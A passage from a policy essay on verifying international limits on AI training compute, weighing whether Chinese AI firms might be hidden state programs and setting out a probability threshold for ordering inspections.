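That comparison probably overstates the danger. The estimate for K3 assumes Blackwells, and the missing chips may have been older. If they were all H100s, they would equal only about 22,000 Blackwells by peak speed, or 7 to 11 runs. Nvidia's later statement that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips weakens the comparison further. If 6,800 Blackwells were missing, they would be enough for only two or three runs, though an inspector would still want to find them.

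Both papers assume that a government might be trying to cheat. Inspectors who plan for that don't need to decide first whether DeepSeek is a company or a state program, because checks that could catch a determined state should also catch a start-up.

### The cost of each mistake

An observer who mistakes a state program for a company would look in the wrong places. Accounts, published weights and a founder's assurances could all be accurate while the government moved chips and researchers to an institute that nobody was watching. The scale could also be far larger than anything one start-up could manage. Half of the 3 million H100 equivalents in the AI 2027 scenario, running at 35 per cent of their peak speed, could perform 10²⁵ operations in

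10²⁵ / (1.5 × 10⁶ × 0.35 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 19,000 seconds,

or a little over five hours. No real training run could spread itself so efficiently over so many chips, but even a tenth of them would leave inspectors very little time to react.

The opposite mistake does its damage more slowly. Pearson and colleagues describe it as a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. The party tightens its control over firms because it feels threatened. Foreign governments then see those firms as a danger and restrict them, which gives the party another reason to tighten its control. In 2016 the European Commission described Chinese firms' business in rich democracies as a "reciprocal benefit", but three years later it saw a major security risk. Pearson and colleagues treat some disputes as ordinary economic rivalry instead.

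Treating Chinese AI companies as state programs could make them behave more like state programs. It could also make them harder to monitor, because new restrictions can close off sources such as Alibaba's American filings or the records of chips rented abroad.

During a slowdown, the same mistake could also turn one company's cheating into a crisis between governments. If Moonshot secretly broke the limit and Washington assumed that Beijing had ordered it, both countries might start racing again, even though Beijing might have been willing to stop Moonshot if shown the evidence.

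How sure an observer should be depends on what would follow. Let *p* be the chance that a firm is hiding a state program, *M* the cost of missing one and *F* the cost of wrongly treating a company as one. Acting on the suspicion makes sense when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

An unnecessary inspection does little harm. If that harm (*F*) is 1/99 of the harm from missing a secret program (*M*), a probability of just over 1 per cent that a secret program exists is enough to justify an inspection. Abandoning the agreement by mistake might do as much harm as missing a secret program, in which case it would be justified only if the probability were above 50 per cent.
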